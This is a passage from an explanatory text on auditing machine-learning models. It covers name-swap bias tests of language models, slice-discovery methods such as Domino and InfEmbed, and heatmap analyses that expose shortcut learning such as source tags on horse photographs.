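None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, although two of the nine results were no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. A separate test with 48,048 pairs per model compared male and female names. This table shows some results from both:

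| Model and comparison | "Yes" only for the first | "Yes" only for the second | Pairs with different answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, White and Black | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.1 points for White names |
| GPT-5.4-mini, White and Black | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | 0.1 points for Black names |
| Claude 3 Haiku, male and female | 1,137 | 3,926 | 10.5% | 5.8 points for female names |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, male and female | 1,873 | 1,886 | 7.8% | Under 0.1 points |

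GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers more often than GPT-3.5-turbo, but about equally in both directions, so its near-zero gap doesn't mean that names had no effect. It might favour White names for some jobs and Black names for others, or its answers might change with any change of name. Swapping one White name for another would help distinguish these explanations, but Gao and colleagues don't report such a test. They also used a single prompt that required a one-word answer, so an employer's system built on the same model could behave differently.

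Paired tests can miss a bias that depends on two traits. If a model favoured Black women over White women by four points, and White men over Black men by the same amount, the average gap between Black and White names would be zero. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) therefore swaps names from eight combinations of race and gender, with 40 first names for each. Testers can write as many applications as they need, so they don't run short of cases for the smaller groups, as they would when counting errors in existing data.

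### No changed decisions, unequal approvals

Suppose a bank tests two models on the same 500 men and 500 women. The first never receives the applicant's gender and decides by postcode alone. It approves everyone from certain postcodes, where 300 of the men and 200 of the women live. The second approves loans for trucks only if the applicant is a man and loans for nurseries only if the applicant is a woman. Men and women each submit 25 applications for trucks and 25 for nurseries, and the model approves half of each group's other applications.

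| Model | Decisions that change when gender is flipped | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by postcode | 0 of 1,000 | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Uses gender for trucks and nurseries | 100 of 1,000 | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

For these two models, neither the paired test result nor the approval rates by gender could have been predicted from the other. The postcode model passes the paired test, but women get far fewer loans. The other model approves men and women equally often, but it refused 25 women who wanted trucks and 25 men who wanted nurseries because of their gender. In the paired test, 50 of its decisions change in each direction.

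Unequal approval rates are not necessarily errors. To find out whether the postcode model wrongly refuses more women, the bank would need to know which applicants would have repaid, and it usually can't observe this for people it turned down.

Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, object that testing a model by flipping a trait assumes the model uses that trait as an input, when developers often remove it. They add that race and gender are hard to flip in a photograph.

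### The same sentence about seven groups

If each input has a known right answer, a paired test can count errors as well as changes. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used this approach to test how well four current language models recognise hate speech. They used 421 templates that are identical for seven groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants, from HateCheck, a published set of test sentences. For each template, they calculated a group's excess error by taking its error (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one) and subtracting the average error for the other six groups. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women and about one other group, the excess error for women is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They then averaged each group's excess error over the templates.

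All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95%. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 points.

The models also had to give reasons. Hy4 missed 30 hateful templates about women that it recognised for other groups. For 22 of these, it described the sentence as personal dislike or denied that the sentence targeted a group, but it cited protected status when the same sentence was about another group. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but they are useful for deciding what to test next. Adding HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap.

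The models also appeared to flag harmless sentences about some groups more often than others. That gap mostly disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical templates, because it came largely from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of the groups. As with the noisy recordings, the kinds of input differed between groups, and here the paired test corrected a misleading comparison of error rates.

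### DeepInspect

A network can also treat whole classes of object unequally. With labelled images, a confusion matrix shows which classes it mixes up. DeepInspect, a tool that Tian and colleagues introduced, looks for these classes without labels:

1. Run the network on many images and group them by predicted class.
2. For each class, calculate the share of images that activate each neuron above a threshold of 0.5.
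3. Compare these shares for every pair of classes.

The distance between classes a and b is

Δ(a, b) = √ Σ (P(Nᵢ | a) − P(Nᵢ | b))²

where P(Nᵢ | a) is the share of images in class a that activate neuron i. If the distance is unusually small, the network probably confuses the two classes. DeepInspect also calculates how unequally two classes relate to a third class, c:

bias(a, b, c) = |Δ(c, a) − Δ(c, b)| / (Δ(c, a) + Δ(c, b))

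If "baby" is at a distance of 2 from "woman" and 6 from "man", the bias is 4/8, or 0.5. One of the tested networks placed "baby" much closer to "woman" than to "man", and it often misclassified men holding babies as women.

Tian and colleagues checked the results against labelled test images. COCO is a collection of photographs that can each show several of 80 kinds of object, which gives 3,160 pairs of classes. They counted a pair as confused if the network mixed it up more often than the average pair by over one standard deviation, and 178 pairs qualified. DeepInspect flagged 394 pairs and found 138 of the 178, a recall of 78% and a precision of 35%. The 31 pairs it ranked as most suspicious were all among the 178. It found, for example, that the network confused keyboards and mice, reporting a mouse in pictures that showed only a keyboard.

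It did much worse on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Only 5% of the pairs it flagged were truly confused, compared with 21% of the pairs in its top 1%. A simpler method, which compares the weights in the network's last layer, reached 32% in its own top 1%.

DeepInspect detected bias on COCO with 76% recall and 47% precision. The network associated skiing, snowboarding and surfing with men, and misclassified some women doing these sports. But a high bias score doesn't always indicate unfairness. One of the highest scores on ImageNet was for Eskimo dogs and rapeseed in relation to Siberian huskies, which only means that the network confuses two breeds of dog more readily than a dog and a plant. DeepInspect is also limited to the classes the network was trained on. If every cow has the label "cow", it can't compare black cows with brown ones.

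### Where accuracy departs from the average

When the data is a table, a program can search the columns for groups with unusual errors. *Beyond Average Performance* (Torgo, Azevedo and Areosa, 2021) describes two ways to do this, both using cross-validation. An error dependence plot divides one variable, such as age, into ranges and shows how common each kind of error is in each range. Distribution rules cover combinations of variables. The program looks for groups whose confusion matrix differs significantly from that of the whole dataset, and describes each group in words, such as "female, aged 17 to 24".

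Torgo and colleagues applied the rules to a neural network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The Adult dataset they used has 32,561 records.

| Group | Share of records | Accuracy | Wrongly predicted to earn over $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 85.1% | 4.8% |
| People with doctorates | 1.3% | 72.6% | 14.5% |
| Women | 33.1% | 92.6% | 2.2% |
| Women aged 17 to 24 | 7.7% | 99.2% | 0.5% |

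The network overestimated income three times as often for people with doctorates as for people in general. Its accuracy was high for young women, but probably very few of them earned more than $50,000, in which case a network that predicted a low income for all of them would be almost as accurate.

Some of the rules rest on very little data. In a small breast cancer dataset, Torgo and colleagues list several groups in which a model got every prediction wrong, but each group had only three people. A search through so many combinations will turn up some groups like this by chance, so an analyst should check a rule on new data before relying on it. The search also needs columns that describe each case, which photographs and free text usually lack.

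## Finding unknown groups on which a model fails

Slice discovery methods work on photographs, text and other data that has no columns to search. They take a trained network and a set of labelled inputs, and return groups of similar inputs on which the network does badly.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from medicine. Some networks trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to look for chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat the condition. These networks often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who may not have been treated yet. If nobody has recorded which X-rays show a drain, an analyst can't compare the error rates with and without one, and may never think of doing so.

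### Higher loss and something in common

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, set two requirements for an error slice. The average loss in the slice must exceed the average over all inputs by a chosen margin ε:

E[ℓ(f(x), y) | x in slice] > E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + ε

The slice must also be as coherent as possible, meaning that a person can see what its members have in common. Without this requirement the problem would be trivial, because the analyst could simply select the 400 misclassified animal photographs from the earlier example. That slice would have an error rate of 100%, but the analyst would learn nothing from it.

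Eyuboglu and colleagues compare each slice with the remaining inputs instead of with all of them, and use a margin of 10 percentage points in accuracy. The night photographs would qualify, since the classifier gets 60% of them right, compared with 97.1% of the others. Both papers search data that the network did not train on, because a deep network gets nearly all its training examples right.

Loss is easy to measure, but coherence has no agreed formula. The methods differ mainly in what they treat as similar.

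### Domino in three steps

Domino first turns each image into an embedding using CLIP, a separate network trained on images paired with text. CLIP places an image close to phrases that describe it.

Next, Domino fits a mixture model, which assumes that the data comes from a limited number of overlapping clusters. Each cluster has its own typical embeddings, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions by the network under study. The fitting procedure looks for the clusters that make the data most probable, by maximising

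Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here Sⱼ is a cluster, zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its label and ŷᵢ is the network's prediction. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with appearance.

Suppose a network mistakes a husky for a wolf, and the husky could belong to either of two equally large clusters, A and B. Its embedding is twice as probable under A. With γ = 0, only appearance counts, so the husky belongs to A with a probability of 67%. With γ = 1, the network's predictions count too. If the clusters have the same mix of labels, but the network predicted "wolf" for 10% of A and 80% of B, the weights of A and B are 2 × 0.1 and 1 × 0.8, so the husky belongs to B with a probability of 80%. This is how Domino separates errors from correct predictions on similar-looking inputs.

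Finally, Domino describes each cluster in words. It averages the embeddings in the cluster and subtracts the average for the most common class, which removes "husky" and leaves something like "snow". It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the remainder.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings with known weak slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and some broke a correlation that the network could have learned, such as birds appearing against the sky. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

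On slices that broke a correlation, the much simpler method of sorting images into the cells of the confusion matrix did better than Domino's mixture model. This is probably because a single cell already contains the slice. For example, if a network takes sky as a sign of birds, its false positives will mostly be images of sky without birds.

When Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced CLIP's embeddings of photographs with the failing network's own, precision fell by nearly 15 points. The gap was much smaller for slices that broke a correlation, since a network that relies on a correlated feature, such as the sky, has to represent it in some form.

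Even with CLIP, Domino missed almost two thirds of the planted slices, so an analyst can't assume that a model works well on a group just because Domino didn't list it.

### Combinations of tags

Some methods extend Torgo and colleagues' search from table columns to photographs. A model first tags every object in each photograph, and a program then looks for combinations of tags whose photographs the network handles badly.

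*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the tagging method HiBug2 with a new method that starts from whole sentences. In the new method, a language model proposes possible causes of failure, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and a second model, which can process images, scores how well each object fits the sentence. The test data came from networks that locate objects in photographs, and three experts had defined the true error slices.

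| Method | Slices returned | Share that matched a true slice | Share of true slices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag combinations (HiBug2) | 3,666 | 36% | 71% |
| Sentences (GH-ESD) | 102 | 74% | 90% |

Tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded" leave out what is in front of the bicycle, and no combination of simple tags describes a dumpster that looks like a truck. The comparison may overstate the advantage of sentences, though, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that proposed many of them, also judged whether each slice matched a true one. The gap was smaller on a different measure that used human annotations of the images. Of the ten objects ranked highest for each true slice, 73% were correct with sentences and 63% with tags.

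### Wrong for the same reason

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) groups test examples by the training examples that influenced their predictions, because two photographs can look alike and be misclassified for different reasons. Its method, InfEmbed, uses influence functions, which estimate how each training example affected a prediction. It groups two errors together if the same training examples helped or harmed both predictions. Each test example has as many influence values as there are training examples, so InfEmbed compresses them to about 100 numbers before clustering.

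If we consider only the network's last layer, the similarity of two examples is

(y − p)·(y′ − p′) × (x·x′)

where y is the correct answer written as ones and zeros, p is the list of predicted probabilities and x is the network's internal representation of the input. Take a husky that the network called a wolf with 90% confidence. For the classes husky and wolf, y − p is (0.9, −0.9). Another husky with the same error gives a first factor of 1.62, while a wolf that the network called a husky with the same confidence gives −1.62. A husky that it classified correctly with 99% confidence gives only 0.018. Errors of the same kind therefore attract each other, opposite errors repel, and confident correct predictions hardly count. Domino needs the setting γ to achieve something similar.

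Wang and colleagues applied InfEmbed to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, searching for groups of at least 25 images on which the model's accuracy was at most 40%. One of the 25 groups it found contained vine snakes and analog clocks. The training images that had most harmed these predictions all showed a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. A method that groups whole images by appearance would probably have separated the snakes from the clocks.

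InfEmbed also did well on X-rays of hands, where earlier tests had found that heatmaps could not reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. Wang and colleagues added a tag, stripe or blur to every training image of one age group and left the test images unchanged. In all three cases, the worst slice consisted of test images from that age group, and about 80% of the most harmful training images had the added mark. But every training image in the age group had the mark, so a person still has to look at the images, not just the list, to work out whether the mark or something else about the group caused the errors.

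On the photographs in Domino's benchmark, InfEmbed's precision was 0.65 for rare slices, compared with 0.40 for Domino. For slices that broke a correlation, InfEmbed's precision was 0.55 and Domino's was 0.45. Unlike Domino, InfEmbed needs access to the network's parameters and training data.

### Neighbours of neighbours

Yu and colleagues assume that real images occupy only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the embedding space. Two faces can be far apart in a straight line and still be connected by a chain of similar faces. The method links each image to its nearest neighbours and defines the compactness of a slice as the number of links inside it divided by the number of images.

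Ordinary variance was a poor measure of coherence. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the embeddings of blond men had a higher variance (39.6) than those of blond people overall (36.2), even though blond men are the more specific group. Compactness, by contrast, rose every time Yu and colleagues narrowed a group in this way.

Their algorithm gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

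Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the loss on image i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is one of the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The weights can't add up to more than a set share of the dataset, which limits the size of the slice. If λ is 0.1, replacing an isolated image that has a loss of 2.0 with one that has a loss of 1.5 is worthwhile only if the new image adds more than five links.

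The algorithm needs only losses, so it also works for networks that don't choose between classes. In one test, a network located pedestrians in pictures taken from cars. Its score was 71.4% overall and 53.8% on the slice the algorithm found, and the sampled pictures from that slice were all taken at night. The sampled pictures with the highest losses had no obvious pattern. In CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, the algorithm found a slice of blond people on which accuracy was 33.8%, compared with 76.4% for all blond people. The sampled faces were all male. Domino's slice had a similar accuracy but mixed men and women.

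Yu and colleagues also report that their slices are the most compact, but this is weak evidence because their algorithm maximises compactness. Stronger evidence is that the algorithm beat Domino on all three kinds of planted slice. On rare slices, for example, its precision was 61%, compared with Domino's 53%. These figures can't be compared directly with InfEmbed's, because the two papers used different parts of the benchmark.

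### Concepts inside the network

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) groups the errors of concept bottleneck models, which are networks that first predict concepts people understand, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. The method finds the concepts that most affect the misclassified examples, clusters these examples by their concept scores, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which examples belong to it.

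This can reveal which stage of the network's processing failed. One test network had to add two handwritten digits. In one slice, it read the right-hand digit 3 as a 2, so it gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. In another, it recognised both digits as 1 but still got the sum wrong. In training, 90% of the images with two 1s had been red, and this slice consisted of pairs of 1s in other colours. Better examples of the digit 3 might fix the first problem, while the second needs more pairs of 1s in colours other than red.

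A network that separated waterbirds from landbirds misclassified one slice of landbirds, and the error evidently depended on size as well as background. The network correctly classified about 80% of landbirds photographed on water, so a water background was usually not enough to cause an error. In the misclassified slice, the network had also wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds.

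CB-SLICE recovered the known slices in this dataset with a precision of 0.83, compared with 0.62 for Domino on the same network. But it works only on concept bottleneck models, and somebody has to supply the list of concepts. It also clusters only errors, which Konforti and colleagues think explains some of its advantage. Its slices alone therefore can't give an error rate.

### What people concluded from the slices

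Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slices lead people to correct beliefs about a network. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four slices from Domino and four from PlaneSpot, a method that clusters the network's embeddings together with its confidence. As a baseline, they made four more slices for each kind by drawing misclassified images at random, which brought the total to 60.

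The participants were 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without being told which method had produced them. For every slice, they looked at the top 20 images, with the errors marked in red, and described one group on which they thought the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". They also marked the images that fitted their description and rated how hard it had been to write. Three people saw each slice, and the study produced 180 descriptions in total.

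Johnson and colleagues then checked each description by searching for images that matched it, whether or not the network had got them right, and confirming up to 40 matches by eye. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a sample of 100 images of the same object. They left out 44 descriptions for which they could not find 15 matching images.

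| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino may have had a slight advantage, since it uses CLIP to form its slices and the researchers also used CLIP to find the matching images. Still, the result suggests that a good slice discovery method is much better than looking at a random sample of errors, which misled people about two times in three.

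Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than the random errors, but the number of images that fitted a description was almost uncorrelated with whether the description was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all the slices from the two methods. Earlier studies had often judged methods by whether people could describe most of the images in a slice, but this turns out to be a poor indicator of whether the description is correct.

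People also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two methods, and three different descriptions for 30%. The problem a team fixes may therefore depend on which engineer looks at the slice.

### Twenty giraffes among trees

A slice can mislead because the method selects images partly by whether the network gets them wrong. Suppose a network misses 10% of giraffes, whatever the background, and the dataset has 200 photographs of giraffes among trees. The network misses about 20 of these, so its accuracy on them is about 90%, the same as on giraffes in general. A method that looks for similar images with a high error rate could return 15 of the misses and 5 of the successes. This slice has an accuracy of 25% and every picture in it shows trees, so a reasonable person would wrongly conclude that trees confuse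 the network.

To check the belief, the analyst has to collect every photograph that fits the description, including those the model gets right. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) call this semantic slicing and present SemSlicer, a tool that does it for text. The user enters a concept, such as "Muslim". A large language model labels a few examples, and a smaller, cheaper one uses them to decide whether each text in the dataset relates to the concept. The user can then compare accuracy on the matching texts with accuracy on the whole dataset.

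Searching for keywords is cheaper but misses many relevant examples. In a set of hotel reviews, the word "location" appeared in only 6% of the sentences about location. Yang and colleagues read 30% of these sentences and wrote a longer list of phrases, which still found only 65% of them. SemSlicer took about 15 minutes to label 6,000 online comments for one concept and cost between $0.26 and $9.56, depending on the settings. The researchers estimated that paying people to do the same job would cost $432.

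SemSlicer was tested on 26 groups that the datasets' creators had already labelled. Models did significantly worse than average on seven of them, and SemSlicer detected all seven. It raised one false alarm, for sentences about gay people. The model's accuracy on the sentences labelled as belonging to this group was 70.6%, close to its average of 69.4%, but its accuracy on the sentences SemSlicer selected was 63.8%.

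SemSlicer found the weak groups even though it often mislabelled texts. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time on texts about a concept and 70% of the time elsewhere. If half of the selected texts aren't about it, accuracy on the selection is about 60%, which is still noticeably below 70% in a large enough sample. But a small gap could become too small to detect.

The wording of the concept also matters. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". The researcher wanted texts about unequal power between men and women, and searching for "power imbalance" worked better.

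### A thousand harmless groups

Searching through many groups produces false alarms even if the analyst checks each group in full. If an analyst tests 1,000 groups at the 5% level, and the model does no worse on any of them than it does overall, about 50 will still show a significant problem by chance.

A group can have a high observed error rate by chance. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of 25 images each, and the network's true error rate is 10% in every group. About 33 groups will then have at least six errors, an observed error rate of 24% or more. If none of the 3,666 tag combinations from HiBug2 affected the error rate, testing each at the 5% significance level would produce about 183 false alarms.

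If there are also 20 groups on which the network really does badly, and the test detects 80% of such groups, the analyst gets about 66 alarms, of which 16 are real. Repeating the test on fresh data for only these 66 groups will flag about 13 of the 16 real ones and two or three of the 50 false ones.

Statistical corrections are an alternative. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 1,000 groups, each group's p-value must be at most 0.005%. This rarely produces false alarms, but it misses many real problems. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. With 1,000 groups, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × (its rank ÷ 1,000). It flags that group and all those before it. For example, if the tenth smallest p-value is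 below 0.0005, it flags at least ten groups.

Zhang and colleagues test each of their sentences by checking whether errors become more common as objects fit the sentence better. Their main test sorts the objects by fit, looks at many short stretches of the sorted list and keeps the steepest rise in errors, which can make noise look like a trend. They also tried a rank-correlation version, which did about as well and gave stable results under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

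Correcting for the number of groups tested isn't enough if the method used the errors to draw the groups' boundaries, as Domino does. Such a method has in effect already selected from a vast number of possible groups, and nobody knows how many to correct for. An analyst should therefore find slices in one part of the data and test them in another, using each slice's description to pick the test images instead of reusing the original ones. Splitting the data makes the estimates less precise. Halving the 300 night photographs, for example, would widen the margin around their 40% error rate from 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Splitting also can't reveal a group that is missing from the dataset, which is one reason to generate new inputs as well.

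### A tree of skills

Benchmarks for language models often contain thousands of questions but report a single score. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, describe a way to find the skills that a model lacks:

1. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each question requires.
2. Another model turns the descriptions into embeddings.
3. A program splits the questions into clusters of similar skills, then splits each cluster again, until it reaches single questions.
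4. A language model names each cluster by summarising the clusters inside it.

The result is a tree with the whole benchmark at the top and narrower skills further down. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions on combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

EvalTree forms its groups from the questions, without using the model's answers. Every trigonometry question belongs to the same branch whether the model got it right or wrong, so the groups don't contain the excess of errors found in the giraffe slice.

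To find weaknesses, EvalTree tests whether the model's accuracy in each cluster is significantly below a threshold chosen by the user. Suppose the threshold is 60%. If the model gets 49 of 100 questions right, its accuracy is significantly below the threshold, since a model with a true accuracy of 60% would do this badly less than 2% of the time. Getting 10 of 20 right isn't significant, because that model would do this badly about 24% of the time. EvalTree reports a cluster only if accuracy is also significantly below the threshold in all its reasonably large sub-clusters. If a model does badly at algebra overall but well at basic arithmetic, EvalTree keeps going down the tree until it finds the part of algebra where the model does badly.

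Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of clusters tested, and suggest that users allow for this when choosing the threshold. But when they placed held-out questions in the tree, models generally scored below the threshold on those that landed in the weak clusters.

Another experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on extra problems generated for the weaknesses that EvalTree had found in it. The model's accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as it did with the same number of problems on general mathematical reasoning. This is good evidence that the weaknesses were real and not just a convenient way to sort the questions.

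A cluster on which a model does poorly can also reveal a fault in the benchmark. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. In a cluster about inclusive and ethical communication, EvalTree found that two small models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of the requests in the cluster were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused, so GPT-4's low rank there reflected the voters' preferences more than a lack of skill.

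### Seventeen kinds of wrong answer

EvalTree shows which questions a model gets wrong, but two models can fail the same trigonometry question for different reasons. One may choose the wrong formula, and the other may make an arithmetic mistake. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the wrong answers.

The ErrorMap method begins with a local analysis of each error. A language model acting as analyst receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and correct answers from other models. It lists the steps that a correct solution needs and checks each of them against the wrong answer, quoting the relevant passage. It then identifies the first major error, because later ones often follow from it, and gives it a short label.

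In the second, global stage, a language model reads the labels in batches, proposes categories and revises them as it reads more. It then assigns every error to a category, and can repeat the process within each category to find narrower ones. This resembles tagging misclassified photographs by hand, but a program can do it for thousands of answers.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used ErrorMap on 83 models and 35 datasets, covering general knowledge, medicine, tables, programming and the use of software tools. They sampled about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in total. The result, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories of error. The most common is faulty logical reasoning, followed by leaving out a required element, computation errors, wrong identification and misreading the task.

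The most interesting finding is that missing elements were the second most common type of error. These answers are often partly right but leave out a detail the question asked for or ignore one of its constraints. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found little earlier research on this problem, although it was more common than computation errors. If a developer saw only that a model had failed a set of reasoning questions, they might train it on harder reasoning instead of on answering the whole question.

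The ranking depends on the choice of datasets, since a collection with more arithmetic would contain more computation errors. It is based on error counts and doesn't give error rates. Some of the categories also seem to overlap. A proof that lacks a necessary step could count as "missing required element" or as "incomplete reasoning", and the label the analyst model assigns would affect the ranking.

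## Mapping a model's behaviour across a dataset

An analyst can map how a classifier behaves on all the images in a dataset, including those it gets right. This can reveal shortcuts that give right answers, which a search for groups with high error rates can miss. One kind of map groups images by their heatmaps, and another links images with similar predictions.

### Grouping heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It usually works on one class at a time:

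1. Compute a heatmap for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the pixels.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small grid, such as 20 by 20 squares, by adding up the relevance in each square.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours.
4. Find groups of heatmaps that have many links inside them and few links to the rest.
5. Have a person look at the images and heatmaps in each group.

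The fourth step uses spectral clustering. The program fills a table W with a 1 for every pair of linked heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair. A second table, D, holds each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. The program then calculates the eigenvalues of

L = D − W

An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches certain vectors without turning them. This matrix has as many zero eigenvalues as there are completely separate groups.

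Suppose six heatmaps form two triangles, each heatmap linked to the other two in its triangle. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. If we add one link between the triangles, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Strictly speaking there is now one group, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still points to two. Groups of real heatmaps are rarely completely separate, so Lapuschkin and colleagues look for jumps like this one. (In their experiments they used a rescaled version of L, which allowed them to compare classes of different sizes.)

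None of these steps can distinguish a shortcut from a sensible strategy. A group shows only that a pattern recurs in the heatmaps, so a person has to decide whether the pattern is relevant to the task.

### A source tag on horses

The main example uses PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep network pretrained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. The Fisher vector classifier summarises small patches of the image using a fixed procedure, then applies a weighted sum.

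The deep network was much better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.1% against 60.0% for the other classifier. (Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the images that contain an object above those that don't.) But on horses the two were almost equal, at 81.6% and 80.5%, so nobody could tell from the scores that they were recognising horses in different ways.

The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs had a small tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The tags appeared in both the training and test images, so using them raised a classifier's test score. Researchers had relied on this benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

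To test whether the tag mattered, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited it out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture a horse.

To see how much the tag mattered across the dataset, the researchers compared all the horse photographs that had a tag with all those that didn't. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in the tagged photographs than in the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network.

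The researchers had already found the tag by reading heatmaps, so the horse photographs mainly tested whether SpRAy could recover a known shortcut. It found four groups. In one, the heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another they highlighted hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. The other two contained tagged photographs, one group in portrait format and the other in landscape. When the researchers clustered the photographs themselves, or the deep network's heatmaps, they found only one main group. The tag covers too few pixels to make tagged photographs look alike, and they formed groups only because the Fisher vector classifier responded to them in the same way.

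Both classifiers did better on horses with hurdles, but the network's heatmaps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees rather than the hurdles. Error rates alone might have suggested that both classifiers relied on the hurdles. Many of these photographs show a horse jumping towards the camera, a view that may be easier to recognise. Editing out the hurdles would be a stronger test of whether the classifiers relied on them.

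### Blue bands around aeroplanes

The deep network also used a shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected its heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. SpRAy drew their attention to the aeroplane class, whose eigenvalues had several unusually large jumps. In one small group of aeroplane images, the heatmaps were brightest along the top and bottom edges.

The cause was the way the photographs had been prepared. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had scaled down each photograph and filled the gaps by repeating its edge pixels. A photograph of a plane in flight therefore gained smooth blue bands above and below. An analyst could easily dismiss a bright edge in one heatmap as noise, but it is much harder to overlook in a whole group of heatmaps.

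The researchers tested this explanation by making the images square in five other ways: mirroring the picture at its edges, cropping it, or adding bands of sky blue, a random colour or random noise. For photographs of aeroplanes, each method lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Noise lowered it the most, and sky blue lowered it much less than a random colour did. For photographs without aeroplanes, plain bands of a suitable colour raised the score. Consistent with the heatmaps, the effect was larger in the roughly 3,800 landscape photographs, which have bands at the top and bottom, than in the roughly 900 portrait ones, which have them at the sides.

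The network evidently used the padding in part, but most of the relevance for aeroplanes still fell on the planes themselves. The tests measured changes in the score, so they don't show how many predictions the padding would make wrong. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that a camera pointed at an empty sky might produce many false alarms.

### Adding heatmaps up

Averaging heatmaps is a simpler way to summarise them. The Fisher vector classifier's average heatmap for boats was brightest at the bottom of the image, where the water usually is. When given a picture of a shipwreck on land, the classifier predicted an aeroplane. Its design encourages this kind of shortcut because it computes separate features for different areas of the image, and the final weighted sum can give a large weight to whatever usually appears in one area.

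If people have drawn boxes around the objects, a single number can describe how much a classifier relies on the surroundings:

μ = average relevance per pixel outside the box ÷ average relevance per pixel inside it

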